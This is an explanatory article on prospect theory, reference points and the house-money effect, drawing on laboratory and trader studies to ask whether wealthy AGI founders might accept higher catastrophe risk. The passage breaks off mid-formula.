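# Prior gains, reference points and risk-taking by people who have already succeeded

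## How people judge risk from a reference point

People usually judge a gamble by comparing its possible outcomes with a neutral level, called the reference point, rather than by the total wealth or welfare it would leave them with. They count anything above that level as a gain and anything below it as a loss, and they treat gains and losses differently. The reference point is often what a person has today, but earlier wins and losses, hopes, fears and the wording of a choice can all move it. Researchers first studied small money bets in the laboratory and later turned to traders, managers and patients.

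The same question arises for the people who build advanced artificial intelligence. Several companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and some of their founders concede that it could cause a catastrophe that kills everyone. One argument for expecting them to be careful is that their own lives are at stake. A factory owner who poisons a river can avoid the harm by living upstream, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill the AI developer, the developer's family and the shareholders. The argument has some force, but a developer who considers only their own survival counts one life out of about eight billion and so ignores nearly all of the harm.

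The survival argument also assumes that developers give their own lives heavy weight when comparing them with the prize. Every person facing such a gamble has a risk threshold, the highest chance of catastrophe at which they still prefer the gamble to the safe option, and the argument implies that developers' thresholds are low. Past gains could raise the threshold. A founder who has already made a fortune may think of it as winnings, so that losing it feels like going back to the start. This is the house-money effect, a greater willingness to take risks after winning in an earlier risky choice. A loss frame could also raise the threshold, if a founder sees the safe option as a loss already under way because everyone ages and dies or because a rival will get there first.

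A high threshold does not prove that a reference point has shifted. Success may have changed the founder's belief about the odds. Someone who has beaten long odds twice may think the third attempt is less dangerous than it is. Or the founder may have reasonably judged that the gamble is worth taking, given what they want and what they could lose. The reference point is a separate explanation only when a choice changes while the odds and the final outcomes stay the same.

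### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 as a description of how people choose under risk. They contrasted it with expected utility theory, in which a person assigns a value to each level of final wealth and weights it by its probability. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) illustrated the difference with a $20 bet on a fair coin. Under expected utility theory, someone with wealth W compares W with an even chance of W + $20 or W − $20. They considered this psychologically unrealistic because people facing such a bet think about winning or losing $20 and hardly at all about their total assets.

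Two regularities describe how people value these changes. Loss aversion means that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. Diminishing sensitivity means that each further unit of gain or loss matters less the farther it lies from the reference point, so that the step from losing $100 to losing $200 hurts less than the step from nothing to losing $100. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put both into one formula, where x is the distance from the reference point:

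v(x) = x^0.88 for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses (x < 0)

The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion, and the exponent below 1 represents diminishing sensitivity. The theory also includes probability weighting, in which people act as if small chances were larger than they are and as if moderate and large chances were smaller than they are.

The two numbers are medians from a small study. Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford choose repeatedly between a gamble and a series of sure amounts, over three one-hour sessions each, and then fitted the formula to each student's choices separately. The pattern also appears in some of the raw answers. To accept an even chance of losing $100, the median student wanted an even chance of winning $202. When the chance of the larger outcome was a half or more, all 25 students mostly avoided risk with gains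 and mostly took risks with losses.

### A manager who has lost $10 million

Thaler and Johnson (1990), in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, asked how people combine earlier gains and losses with the payoffs of a new choice. In one example, a manager whose division has lost $10 million must choose between two projects. Project A makes a sure $5 million. Project B has an even chance of making $20 million or losing $5 million. Textbook advice is to ignore the $10 million, which is gone either way, and compare what each project would add from today.

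Whether the manager can follow that advice depends on her mental account, the set of outcomes a person adds up together when judging a choice. If she has closed the account on the old loss, the projects start from zero. If the account is still open, she starts $10 million down, and every payoff shrinks by that amount. The 1992 formula, applied in millions of dollars with the even odds at face value, gives these scores:

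| Reference point | Project A | Project B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | v(5) = 4.12 | ½v(20) + ½v(−5) = 2.34 | A |
| Before the loss | v(−5) = −9.27 | ½v(10) + ½v(−15) = −8.40 | B |

The projects and the resulting bank balances are identical in both rows, but the manager's choice changes with her reference point. If she measures from today, she chooses A, because B could bring a new loss, where the value curve is steepest. If she measures from before the loss, A leaves her $5 million down for certain. B's bad outcome takes her from $10 million down to $15 million down, on a flatter part of the curve, and its good outcome gives her a $10 million profit, so she chooses B. The special attraction, after a loss, of a gamble that could cancel the loss is called the break-even effect. Adding Tversky and Kahneman's probability weights changes B's scores to about 1.66 and −7.88 but doesn't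 change either choice.

Escalation of commitment is a related pattern, in which people put more into a course of action because of what they have already put in. If project B were another round of spending on the product that lost the money, the manager's open account would make her more likely to escalate. She might also escalate for other reasons, such as wanting to prove that her original decision was right.

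The earlier loss pushes the manager towards Project B, the option with the higher expected return, so her switch should not be read as a lapse in judgement. B is worth $7.5 million on average and A only $5 million, so a company that could easily absorb a $5 million loss would want B from the start. An observer who saw only that she chose B could not tell whether she was trying to recover the loss, had become more optimistic about B's odds, or had worked out the average.

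The formula also allows a rough comparison between a past gain and a loss frame. Suppose a person holds $100 and can keep it or take a gamble that either doubles it or wipes it out. If they have just won the $100 and still measure from zero, they will accept up to a 29 per cent chance of losing it all, because by Tversky and Kahneman's estimates a sure gain of $100 is as attractive as a 71 per cent chance of $200. If they measure from the $200 they hope to reach, keeping the $100 counts as a loss. They will then accept up to a 64 per cent chance of losing it all, because a sure loss of $100 is as bad as a 64 per cent chance of losing $200. If they measure from the $100 they hold, the same formula and weights give a threshold of about 21 per cent.

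Someone who cared only about the average payoff would stop at 50 per cent. So in this example a past gain makes people less timid but still cautious, while a loss frame makes them take bets that lose money on average. These figures come from students and involve sums of a few hundred dollars, and nobody has measured such a curve for human extinction. The ordering of the two effects and the large gap between them might carry over.

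### How well the theory has held up

The basic choice patterns are among the more reliable findings in psychology. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) put the original 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currencies and amounts. The 1979 study used 20 two-way choices, arranged in 13 contrasts, to show where people depart from expected utility. Twelve of the 13 contrasts replicated, though with somewhat smaller effects. But the questions were hypothetical and one-off, so they show little about what people do after they actually win or lose.

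The size of loss aversion is less settled. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955 (95 per cent interval 1.820 to 2.102), a little under the 1992 estimate of 2.25. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) reports lower figures from two earlier pooled analyses, between 1.49 and 1.73 for consumers' brand choices and 1.31 for lotteries that mix gains and losses.

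With the exponent kept at 0.88 and the odds at face value, the old loss changes the manager's choice only if the loss-aversion factor lies between about 1.39 and 2.92, as 1.955 does. At 1.31 she takes B from either starting point, while above 2.92 B's bad outcome weighs so heavily that she chooses A both times. Prospect theory therefore does not imply that every past loss leads to a gamble, even for someone who has kept the account open.

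Oprea (2024) raised a more radical challenge in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*. He showed participants sets of 100 boxes, such as 90 boxes with $25 in each and 10 empty ones, and asked what each set was worth to them. In the lottery version, participants received the contents of one box opened at random. In the version Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, they received the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for the example set. A mirror carries no risk, so any price other than the average is an error.

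Participants nevertheless mispriced mirrors in much the same way as lotteries. They paid too little for sets with many winning boxes and too much for sets with few, and they made matching errors with losses. The pattern was about 97 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Apparent loss aversion was about 80 per cent as strong, even though anyone who priced those mirrors cautiously had no real prospect of loss. People who badly mispriced mirrors also tended to badly misprice lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what researchers take for an attitude to risk comes from the difficulty of working out what a complicated option is worth.

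Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, re-analysed his data and attributed his results to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the participants had made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. In the remaining quarter, the median participant priced mirrors at their true value and lotteries much as prospect theory predicts. On the research-methods blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn explained how confusion alone can produce the pattern prospect theory predicts. Someone who answers at random will on average land near the middle of the price scale, which is too high for a 10 per cent chance of $25 and too low for a 90 per cent chance. He also found that 21 per cent of participants gave plainly incoherent answers, such as valuing the 10 per cent chance above the 90 per cent chance, compared with about 3 per cent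 in earlier experiments.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that his critics had got their result by switching from the mean to the median. Among participants who made no mistakes, the mean prices of mirrors still departed from their true value in the direction of prospect theory in every task he analysed. He also said that the comprehension questions were meant to train people out of confusion, not to measure it. Both sides seem to be right about the numbers. Many people who understood the task priced mirrors correctly, and those who mispriced them mostly erred in the same direction. But a few careless answers would also pull the mean in that direction, so the mean cannot show whether Oprea had found an effect of complexity or ordinary noise.

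New experiments provide better evidence than reanalysis of the old data. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, a working paper based on more than 4,000 participants, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared risky tasks with riskless ones that looked similar. They studied caution over small stakes and the common ratio effect, in which people prefer a sure smaller prize to a likely larger one but switch to the larger one when both chances shrink in proportion. In one experiment, a red box on the screen reminded participants that the riskless task involved no risk. Under treatments like this, both patterns stayed strong in the risky tasks but shrank sharply in the riskless ones. They concluded that most of the resemblance arose because people mistook riskless tasks for risky ones. They did not rerun Oprea's loss-aversion tasks, so that part of his result has been tested less directly.

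In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts Oprea's basic finding but questions his logic. Kahneman and Tversky derived their value curve partly from riskless perception, such as how people sense brightness, loudness and temperature, and they called the resulting choices normatively unacceptable. Wakker argues that finding the same errors without risk would therefore support the theory, with complexity as part of the explanation. In his *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea denied that his paper had rejected prospect theory, which he said had always been a descriptive theory.

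The evidence as of March 2026 favours the view that people do treat risky gains and losses roughly as prospect theory describes, and that confusion made their valuations of lotteries and mirrors, which pay a lottery's average for certain, look more alike than they were. Oprea's argument is still a reason to suspect that any measured attitude to risk may contain considerable error. If difficulty does add to these errors, they may be large when people judge the prospects of AGI, because nobody can list the possible outcomes and average them.

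### Why the theory leaves the reference point open

None of this work gives a rule for finding the reference point in a given case. Tversky and Kahneman divided a decision into two phases. In the framing phase, a person forms a picture of the options and their outcomes, and in the valuation phase, the person scores them. The formula covers only valuation. It starts from a neutral outcome, written 0, which comes from the framing phase. Tversky and Kahneman could list some regularities in how people frame choices, but they admitted that "no formal theory" of framing was available.

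The usual assumption is that people judge risk from the status quo. This works well for a student offered an unexpected bet, but less well for anyone with a history of gains or losses. In the 1979 passages that Wakker quotes, Kahneman and Tversky's comparison with the senses suggests that people adapt to a new level of wealth as they do to a new room temperature. They extended the idea to health and prestige, but did not say how quickly people adapt. A founder who became a billionaire last year may still judge outcomes against their life before, or may already treat the billion as the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman also allowed any outcome to serve as the reference point, so it need not lie in the past or present. For an AGI founder, it could in principle be a life not cut short by ageing, as in Nick Bostrom's calculation that takes death as the baseline, or a race not lost to a competitor.

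This freedom makes the theory easy to abuse, because a reference point chosen afterwards can explain any decision. A founder's gamble can be put down to feeling behind, and a founder's caution to protecting today's wealth. To test for a shifted reference point, a researcher needs evidence independent of the gamble, such as a win handed out at random before the choice, a trading record that shows who was ahead at noon, or a statement made before the decision about what would count as losing. The researcher also has to separate the effect of the reference point from the effects of beliefs and wealth, because a trader who has won all morning may have learned something about the market, and a founder who has sold one company can afford to lose the next.

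## Two laboratory tests of the house-money effect

In a laboratory, researchers can hand out a win or a loss, state the odds of the next gamble, and keep the sums so small that nobody's wealth changes much. Thaler and Johnson found that students gambled more after a gain even under these conditions, and most later work on the house-money effect starts from their results. In an experiment published in 2023, researchers at Kiel University in Germany found that how people got the money they gambled with affected their risk-taking more than whether they had just won.

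### Gambling after a gain and after a loss

For *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, Thaler and Johnson gave students short problems with real money at stake. Each problem stated an outcome that had just occurred and then offered a choice. Three of them began with a gain or loss of $30:

| Earlier outcome | Choice | Share who gambled |
|---|---|---|
| Won $30 | Stop, or take an even chance of winning or losing $9 | 70% |
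| Lost $30 | Stop, or take an even chance of winning or losing $9 | 40% |
| Lost $30 | Take a sure $10, or take a one-in-three chance of $30 | 60% |

The two options in each row have the same average payoff, so a student who cared only about the average had no reason to prefer either. The $9 bet was the same after the gain as after the loss. Comparing the responses in these two cases does not show whether the gain made students bolder or the loss made them more timid. But people usually refuse an even chance of winning or losing the same amount, because of loss aversion, so the 70 per cent who took the bet after the gain is a high share.

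The last row shows the break-even effect. Students who had lost $30 mostly turned down the $9 bet, which could not win back their loss, but mostly accepted a gamble that could. Tversky and Kahneman's formula, with the odds at face value, gives these scores for the two choices:

| Choice after losing $30 | If the old loss is closed | If the old loss is still open |
|---|---|---|
| $9 bet against stopping | −4.32 against 0 | −44.66 against −44.88 |
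| Chance of $30 against a sure $10 | 6.65 against 7.59 | −29.92 against −31.41 |

A student who no longer counted the loss would refuse both gambles. A student who still counted it would be nearly indifferent to the $9 bet and would clearly prefer the chance of $30 to the sure $10. The open account, in which the loss still counts, therefore fits the answers better, though it does not explain why most students refused the $9 bet. Only the $9 bet could deepen the loss, however, so some students may simply have been avoiding a further loss.

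### How the editing rule works

Gamblers call chips they have won from a casino "house money" because losing them feels like handing back something that belonged to the casino. Thaler and Johnson turned this idea into a rule for how people edit a choice before they evaluate it. They called the rule quasi-hedonic editing because people who follow it combine outcomes in roughly the way that pleases them most.

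Suppose someone has just won $15 and can now bet $4.50 on a fair coin. If she loses, she subtracts the $4.50 from her $15 and values the $10.50 that remains. She is still ahead, so loss aversion does not apply to the $4.50. If she wins, she values the $4.50 separately from the $15, as a gain starting from zero. This makes the win look better, because diminishing sensitivity makes two separate gains worth more to her than one gain of the same total.

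With the 1992 formula and the odds at face value, the calculation is:

Stop: v(15) = 10.84

Bet: ½[v(15) + v(4.50)] + ½v(10.50) = ½(10.84 + 3.76) + ½(7.92) = 11.26

She takes the bet. Other ways of combining the same outcomes lead her to refuse it:

| How she combines the outcomes | Bet | Stop | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has no earlier gain, or ignores it | −2.35 | 0 | Refuse |
| She adds both wins and losses to the $15 | 10.79 | 10.84 | Refuse |
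| She subtracts losses but counts wins separately | 11.26 | 10.84 | Accept |

Most of the change comes from subtracting the possible loss from her $15 gain. Without an earlier gain she firmly refuses the bet, but with this subtraction she is close to indifferent. Counting the possible win separately then leads her to accept. The $30 problem doubles both amounts, to a $30 gain and a $9 bet. The formula multiplies every score by the same factor, so her choice stays the same.

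The margin is narrow, though. With Tversky and Kahneman's probability weights, which reduce an even chance to about 0.42, the bet scores 10.73 and she refuses it. So the rule explains why a gain removes most of people's resistance to a fair bet, but not a liking for risk strong enough to make 70 per cent of students gamble.

The rule also has a consequence for large stakes. Let G be the earlier gain and x the amount she could win or lose on an even bet, where x is no larger than G. The score for betting exceeds the score for stopping by

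½[v(x) + v(G − x) − v(G)]

This advantage is largest when she stakes half her winnings and falls to zero when she stakes all of them. If she bets the full $15, a win gives her two gains of $15 and a loss gives her nothing, so the average equals the value of stopping. Any stake above $15 would risk money she had before, so loss aversion would apply to the excess and she would refuse the bet. On this account, house money makes people more willing to gamble part of a gain but gives them no reason to stake more than the whole gain on an even bet.

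At other odds the rule raises the risk threshold only slightly. For someone who has just won $100 and can double it or lose it all, counting the second $100 separately raises the threshold from 29 to about 35 per cent, still well below the 64 per cent for someone who regards keeping the $100 as a loss.

### Whether losing winnings hurts less

Thaler and Johnson inferred the editing rule from choices. Peng, Miao and Xiao (2013), in *Why are gainers more risk seeking*, tested it more directly on Chinese university students, using imagined bets of ¥100. In their opening study, 380 male undergraduates each answered one question. All four versions came down to a sure ¥100 or an even chance of ¥200 and nothing, but the descriptions differed:

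| Description of the choice | Share who took the risk |
|---|---|
| You have just won ¥100 on an even bet; will you bet again? | 51.6% |
| You have your ¥100 allowance with you; will you bet it? | 33.7% |
| Choose between a sure ¥100 allowance and an even chance of ¥200 or nothing | 31.9% |
| The same, but the ¥200 comes as ¥100 now and another ¥100 later | 27.1% |

Students gambled least in the last version, which spelled out the separate gains that the editing rule describes. Peng and colleagues concluded that the rule does not cause the house-money effect. Their test was weak because that version also called the money an allowance instead of winnings and delayed half of the larger prize, and students may have disliked either feature. The bet also put the whole earlier gain at stake. At that stake, the rule makes betting and stopping equally attractive, so an acceptance rate near one half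 is about what one would expect under the rule.

They then asked 80 postgraduates how they would feel about a second bet after winning ¥100 on the first. 87.5 per cent expected to be unhappy if they lost it. Asked to describe that outcome, 80 per cent said they would have lost the ¥100 they had won, and the other 20 per cent said their gain would have shrunk to zero. But when asked about both bets together, 82.5 per cent of the same group said they would have neither gained nor lost. People seem to have moved their reference point up to ¥100 for the second bet and back to zero for the overall result.

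If that is right, winners do experience losing their winnings as a loss, contrary to the editing rule, but they mind it less than losing other money. In a further comparison, students rated how unhappy they would be to lose ¥100, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.33 for gambling winnings and 3.25 for an allowance. The students were also more willing to spend winnings. When asked whether they would spend ¥800 on a luxury tie, 24 per cent said yes if they had won the money gambling, and 2 per cent said yes if it was their monthly allowance.

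The most useful test changed only the label on the money. Students imagined that they had bet their ¥100 allowance and won another ¥100. They had to put aside ¥100 for their mother's birthday present and could bet the other ¥100. When the money left to bet was their winnings, 46.3 per cent would bet again, compared with 31.6 per cent when it was their allowance.

Both groups had the same amount of money and had just had the same luck. A good mood after a win, or a belief in a lucky streak, should have affected them equally, so neither explains the gap of 15 percentage points, which looks like a real effect of mental accounts. But with 95 students in each group, the gap was barely statistically significant, and nobody stood to lose any money. Peng and colleagues also pointed out that students who would never have taken the first bet had to imagine that they had, and might have answered the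 next question as a gambler would.

They tested whether simply having placed a bet makes people more willing to bet again. Ninety more students rated their willingness to bet ¥100 on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 2.30 for those with no earlier bet, 2.07 for those who had bet but did not yet know the result, and 3.77 for those who had won. So only winning raised their willingness to bet. The share of the gain at stake seems to matter too. Peng and colleagues describe an older experiment in which participants received $30 at the start. An even bet of $10 was accepted by 21 of 35 participants, but one of $20 by only 15 of 35. The editing rule gives those two bets the same score, so people may become cautious about their winnings at smaller stakes than the rule implies.

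### Windfalls and money won at risk

In Thaler and Johnson's problems, the students were told they had won the first $30 and did not have to risk anything to get it. Other researchers have used "house money" for any money that comes easily, including the sum an experimenter hands out at the start. Ackert, Charupat and colleagues (2003), in *An Experimental Examination of the House Money Effect in a Multi-Period Setting*, write of people "endowed with house money". Rüdisser, Flepp and Franck (2025), in *Do casinos pay their customers to become risk-averse*, define the house-money effect as greater risk-seeking after windfall gains.

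A windfall here is money received without work or risk. Winnings are money that a person might not have received and, in most real gambles, had to risk other money to get. People may treat the two alike, but that needs testing. If they do not, an experiment that begins with a free payment may measure the effect of the payment and mistakenly attribute it to winning.

The Kiel researchers designed their experiment to separate the two. Each of 241 economics students received €8 and could buy up to ten lottery tickets in each of two rounds. A ticket cost €0.40 and had an even chance of paying €1 or nothing. All of a student's tickets won or lost together on a coin toss, so buying ten meant an even chance of gaining €6 or losing €4. Each ticket made €0.10 on average, so a student who cared only about the average would have bought ten each time. Students had to hand money back at the end to cover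 their losses.

The groups differed in how they got the €8. Some students received it in an envelope just before the lottery. Others received it a week earlier, to give them time to start thinking of it as their own. Some of the students paid early knew only that they could gamble with the money, while others heard the lottery's rules straight away and made a provisional choice that they could revise a week later. The remaining students earned the €8 by filling in two questionnaires, which took most of them about half an hour.

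Students bought the most tickets with money they had just been given and the fewest with money they had earned. The difference between these groups was large enough that chance would produce it less than once in a hundred times. Students who had held the money for a week without making a provisional choice fell between them, although the evidence that they bought more than the earners was weaker. Those who had made a provisional choice bought about as much as the students with fresh windfalls. The contrast is easiest to see at the extremes of the first round:

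| How students got the €8 | Students | Bought no tickets | Bought all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a gift just before the lottery | 60 | 0 | 17 |
| As a gift a week earlier | 64 | 5 | 15 |
| As a gift a week earlier, with a provisional choice | 59 | 3 | 14 |
| As pay for questionnaires | 58 | 9 | 5 |

More than a quarter of the students with fresh windfalls bought every ticket they could, compared with fewer than one in ten of those who had earned their money. Everyone in the windfall group bought at least one ticket, while about one in six earners bought none. Afterwards, ten students in the windfall group wrote that they had felt they were not really gambling with their own money, while only one earner wrote anything similar.

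The Kiel researchers explained the result with a version of Thaler and Johnson's rule. They supposed that some people put the €8 in the same mental account as the lottery and subtract any losses from it, while others keep it in a separate account and feel every lost ticket as a loss. More people should use a single account when the €8 is a windfall than when they have worked half an hour for it.

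The 1992 formula predicts that a student who follows the editing rule will buy all ten tickets and that one who keeps the €8 separate will buy none, because the possible loss weighs more than the larger possible win. Many students bought a number in between, so the formula describes the difference between the groups better than it describes any individual. It does predict the direction of that difference correctly, and since the groups faced the same coin toss and the same sums, the difference is hard to attribute to the odds or to wealth.

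### Winning a round made little difference

After the first coin toss, students learned whether they had won and chose again. The second choice was the test of the house-money effect in the strict sense, because the winners were now ahead from their own gamble. Their gains were still paper gains, because the experimenters settled up only after the second round.

Students with fresh windfalls, students who had held the money for a week without making a provisional choice, and students who had earned it showed no reliable change after either a win or a loss. This comparison excluded students who had bought no tickets, because they had neither won nor lost, and those who had bought all ten, because they could not buy more. That left 131 students across the three groups, about half of them winners. A large, consistent effect should have shown up, but a small one could have been missed.

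Only the students who had made a provisional choice a week earlier reacted clearly, and they became more cautious. None of the winners in that group bought more tickets in the second round. The losers cut back too, so winning cannot be the cause. The Kiel researchers suggested that these students had stuck to their provisional choice to be consistent and felt free to buy fewer tickets once the first round was over. They called this explanation speculative, but 56 of the 59 students in the group said they had remembered the earlier choice when they made the final one.

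Purchases could stay the same on average even if people reacted to the result in opposite ways. The researchers therefore ran another 33 students through the same lottery but made them choose for the second round before they heard the result of the first. Among those who could have bought either more or fewer tickets, half kept the same number, a quarter bought more and a quarter bought fewer. Much of the change between rounds was therefore noise. But students who had heard their result changed their purchases by larger amounts on average, which suggests that the result did influence them, though not all in the same direction.

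Mistaken beliefs about luck could account for this. Some people expect a coin that has come up heads to come up tails next, an error known as the gambler's fallacy. Others commit the hot-hand fallacy and expect someone who has just won to keep winning. In a group with both kinds of people, a win will encourage some and discourage others. So a change in risk-taking after a win may reflect a changed belief about the odds, even when the experimenter states the odds and tosses the coin in front of everyone.

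The same beliefs may help explain why other experiments did find that earlier outcomes mattered. In 2016, the economist Alex Imas found that people took more risk after losses they had not yet settled. His participants played four rounds of a lottery with a one-in-six chance of winning seven times the stake. After three losses in a row, some may have felt that a win was due. Others may have raised their stake to break even, not noticing that a win at the same stake would be enough. The Kiel experiment had only two rounds, each with an even chance of winning, so there was little room for streaks. It also had about twice as many participants as the first of Imas's studies, so the difference is less likely to be due to chance in a small sample.

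*Closing a mental account* reports a rerun of Imas's experiment that supports the idea that the shape of the lottery matters. People took more risk while an earlier gain or loss was still on paper than after it had been settled, but only with positively skewed lotteries, which usually lose a little and occasionally win a lot. The Kiel tickets did not have that shape. The rerun compared paper outcomes with settled ones, so it does not show that skewed lotteries produce a house-money effect in the strict sense. It also leaves open how much the number of rounds matters.

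*How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking*, a study of individual horse bettors, reports a house-money effect in a setting that combines long odds with many rounds. The bettors staked their own money, so the study matches the original idea more closely than most laboratory work does. But a bettor who has picked two winners may also conclude that he is a good judge of horses, and unlike a student guessing coin tosses, he may be right. The strict house-money effect therefore seems to depend on particular conditions, and the clearest evidence from Kiel concerns windfalls.

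### The same choices as a bet or an investment

People's response to an earlier gain depends on how the choice is presented, even when the sums and odds stay the same. In *How Do Prior Outcomes Affect Risk Attitude*, Weber and Zuchel (2005) tried to explain why some studies had found more risk-taking after gains and others more after losses. They gave people the same sequence of risky choices in two formats, a betting game and an investment portfolio. People took more risk after gains than after losses in the betting game, as the house-money effect implies. In the portfolio format, they took more risk after losses, a pattern known as escalation of commitment.

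Mental accounting could plausibly explain the difference. A gambler who has won a round has winnings to bet, and the next round is a separate game. An investor whose holding has fallen tends to see the position as still open, and putting in more money gives it a chance to recover. An earlier working paper on this research, Weber and Zuchel's *How Do Prior Outcomes Affect Risky Choice* (2001), reported that prospect theory's value function could explain some but not all of the results.

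They also reported that escalation in their experiment did not appear to come from a need to justify the original decision. So the manager who has lost $10 million might spend more on the same product even without wanting to look right. But a manager who answers to a board has far more reason to defend an old decision than a student in a laboratory does, so self-justification could still matter in companies.

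### From student winnings to a founder's fortune

A founder's fortune differs from money given out in an experiment in almost every respect that these studies found to matter. The founder worked for it, usually for years, and could have ended up with nothing. The Kiel students who had worked for only half an hour were the most careful with their money, and holding a gift for a week appears to have made others more careful too. If founders treat their wealth as earned money, the laboratory results give no reason to expect them to gamble with it more freely than other people do with theirs.

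Large windfalls outside the laboratory do not clearly encourage risk either. *Financial Windfalls, Portfolio Allocations, and Risk Preferences* (Briggs, Cesarini and colleagues, 2023) used the random award of prizes in three Swedish lotteries and found that a $100,000 windfall lowered the share of a household's portfolio in risky assets by 5 percentage points on average. A smaller share of a larger portfolio can still be more money at risk. A household that went from 40 per cent of $100,000 to 35 per cent of $200,000 would have raised its risky holdings from $40,000 to $70,000. But a household that regarded the prize as house money would presumably have raised the share as well.

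The house-money effect may still apply to founders, for two reasons. First, it depends on how people think of their money, and a founder whose shares rose a hundredfold during a boom may think of most of that rise as luck. A founder's remark that the money never felt like theirs would be some evidence of this. Second, founding companies resembles the gambles in which researchers have found stronger effects of earlier outcomes, since most ventures fail, a few pay enormously, and founders often try more than once.

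Even then, a gamble on AGI would not be the kind that the editing rule makes people more willing to take. The rule makes them more willing to stake part of a gain, but on an even bet that extra willingness disappears once they stake all of it. A catastrophe that killed everyone would take the founder's fortune and also the founder's life, which was not part of the winnings. The odds may be different too. A founder who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten expects a probable gain with a small chance of total loss, which is the reverse of a start-up or a lottery ticket.

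The coin tosses also leave out what founders learn, or wrongly think they have learned, from building a successful company. If successful founders do take larger risks, this is at least as likely to be because their beliefs about the odds have changed as because they feel they are playing with someone else's money.

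## Futures traders after a winning or losing morning

Professional traders face larger stakes than students do. Researchers can use their trading records to see who is ahead at noon, then measure how much risk each trader takes in the afternoon. Two studies used this design and got opposite results.

In *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?*, Coval and Shumway (2005) studied proprietary traders at the Chicago Board of Trade, who trade on their own account instead of for customers. Traders who had lost money in the morning regularly took above-average risk in the afternoon. They also bought contracts at higher prices, and sold them at lower prices, than had been available shortly before.

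Those prices help to distinguish between the explanations. If losing traders had learned something useful in the morning, other traders should have treated their orders as news. Coval and Shumway found instead that other traders seemed to distinguish these trades from informed ones. This is evidence against the idea that the losers had correctly revised their view of the odds, though they may have revised it incorrectly. The trades are also hard to explain as a sound calculation, because the traders accepted worse prices to take more risk. An attempt to break even by the end of the day explains them better.

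Liu, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Prior Consequences and Subsequent Risk Taking*, used trading records for options on Taiwan's main stock index. They found that investors took above-average risk in the afternoon after a profitable morning. The pattern held in all three types of account used by market makers (traders who stand ready to both buy and sell) and among other kinds of participant, so one unusual group is unlikely to have produced it.

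Later studies have not settled the disagreement between the findings from the two cities. *Prior Trading Outcomes and Subsequent Portfolio Risks*, a study of Taiwanese securities dealers from 1996 to 2013, found that dealers took more risk only after gains they had made at low risk, and that losses of any size made no significant difference. *The Effect of Prior Gains and Losses on Current Risk-Taking* followed 12 traders in agricultural futures and options and found that they differed greatly from one another.

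### Why the two markets might differ

Liu and colleagues pointed out that prospect theory can predict either result, depending on the expected return, the length of the trading period and the curvature of the value function. A small calculation shows how much the expected return matters. Suppose a trader has made or lost $10,000 in the morning and still measures from the start of the day. In the afternoon she can stake any amount on one bet with an even chance of winning. With Tversky and Kahneman's formula and the odds at face value, these stakes score highest:

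| Winnings per $1 staked | Best stake after a $10,000 gain | Best stake after a $10,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1.05 | $2,000 | $9,600 |
| $1.20 | $6,200 | $8,400 |
| $1.50 | $9,200 | $7,100 |

After a losing morning, a trader stakes just enough that a win would bring her back to even, so she stakes less when the bet is more generous. After a winning morning, only diminishing sensitivity limits her stake, and a more generous bet outweighs it. Losers therefore take more risk than winners when bets are barely profitable, as in Chicago, but less when bets are very profitable, as in Taiwan. A trader who was exactly even at noon would refuse all three bets.

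This explanation could be right, but the trading results give it little support because the theory allows both outcomes. Someone would still have to show that the Taiwanese traders faced better bets than the Chicago traders.

Changed beliefs could also explain the findings from Taiwan. A profitable morning may be evidence that a trader's method suits that day's market, in which case trading more in the afternoon is sensible. Morning profits also leave a trader with more capital, although one morning's gains should matter little to a well-funded professional.

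Another possibility is that every market contains both kinds of people and the average depends on the proportion of each. The differences among the 12 agricultural traders suggest this, as do the poker records below, in which some players keep playing when ahead and others when behind.

### Whether the earlier result was cashed out

Imas's work on unsettled losses suggests another explanation for the conflicting findings, which is that it matters whether the earlier gain or loss has been cashed out. Christoph Merkle, Jan Müller-Dethard and Martin Weber repeated his experiment for *Closing a mental account* and added a corresponding test for gains. Each of 203 participants received an envelope containing €8 and could stake up to €2 on each of four rolls of a die, with the same one-in-six chance of a sevenfold payout. After the third roll, one group settled up in cash, with losers paying from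 their envelopes and winners being paid. The other group saw their results on a screen but exchanged no money until the end.

The table gives the average change in the stake from the third roll to the fourth. The original study used dollars.

| Earlier result | Experiment | Still on paper | Cashed out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Imas | +$0.23 | −$0.15 | $0.38 |
| Loss | Rerun | +€0.04 | −€0.12 | €0.16 |
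| Gain | Imas | +$0.47 | −$0.08 | $0.55 |
| Gain | Rerun | +€0.13 | −€0.09 | €0.22 |

The last column measures the realisation effect, the extra risk people take while a result is still on paper. The evidence for gains is stronger than the size of either sample suggests, because the effect appeared in both. Imas had only 24 winners and had not analysed them, but Merkle and colleagues later found the effect in his data. The rerun was less convincing for losses, where the difference was less than half the original and could easily have arisen by chance. People with paper losses hardly raised their stakes.

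Merkle and colleagues explained the result for gains with a simple rule. Let Z be a person's paper gain and λ the loss-aversion factor. A new loss of x then hurts by

x, if x is no larger than Z

Z + λ(x − Z), if x is larger than Z

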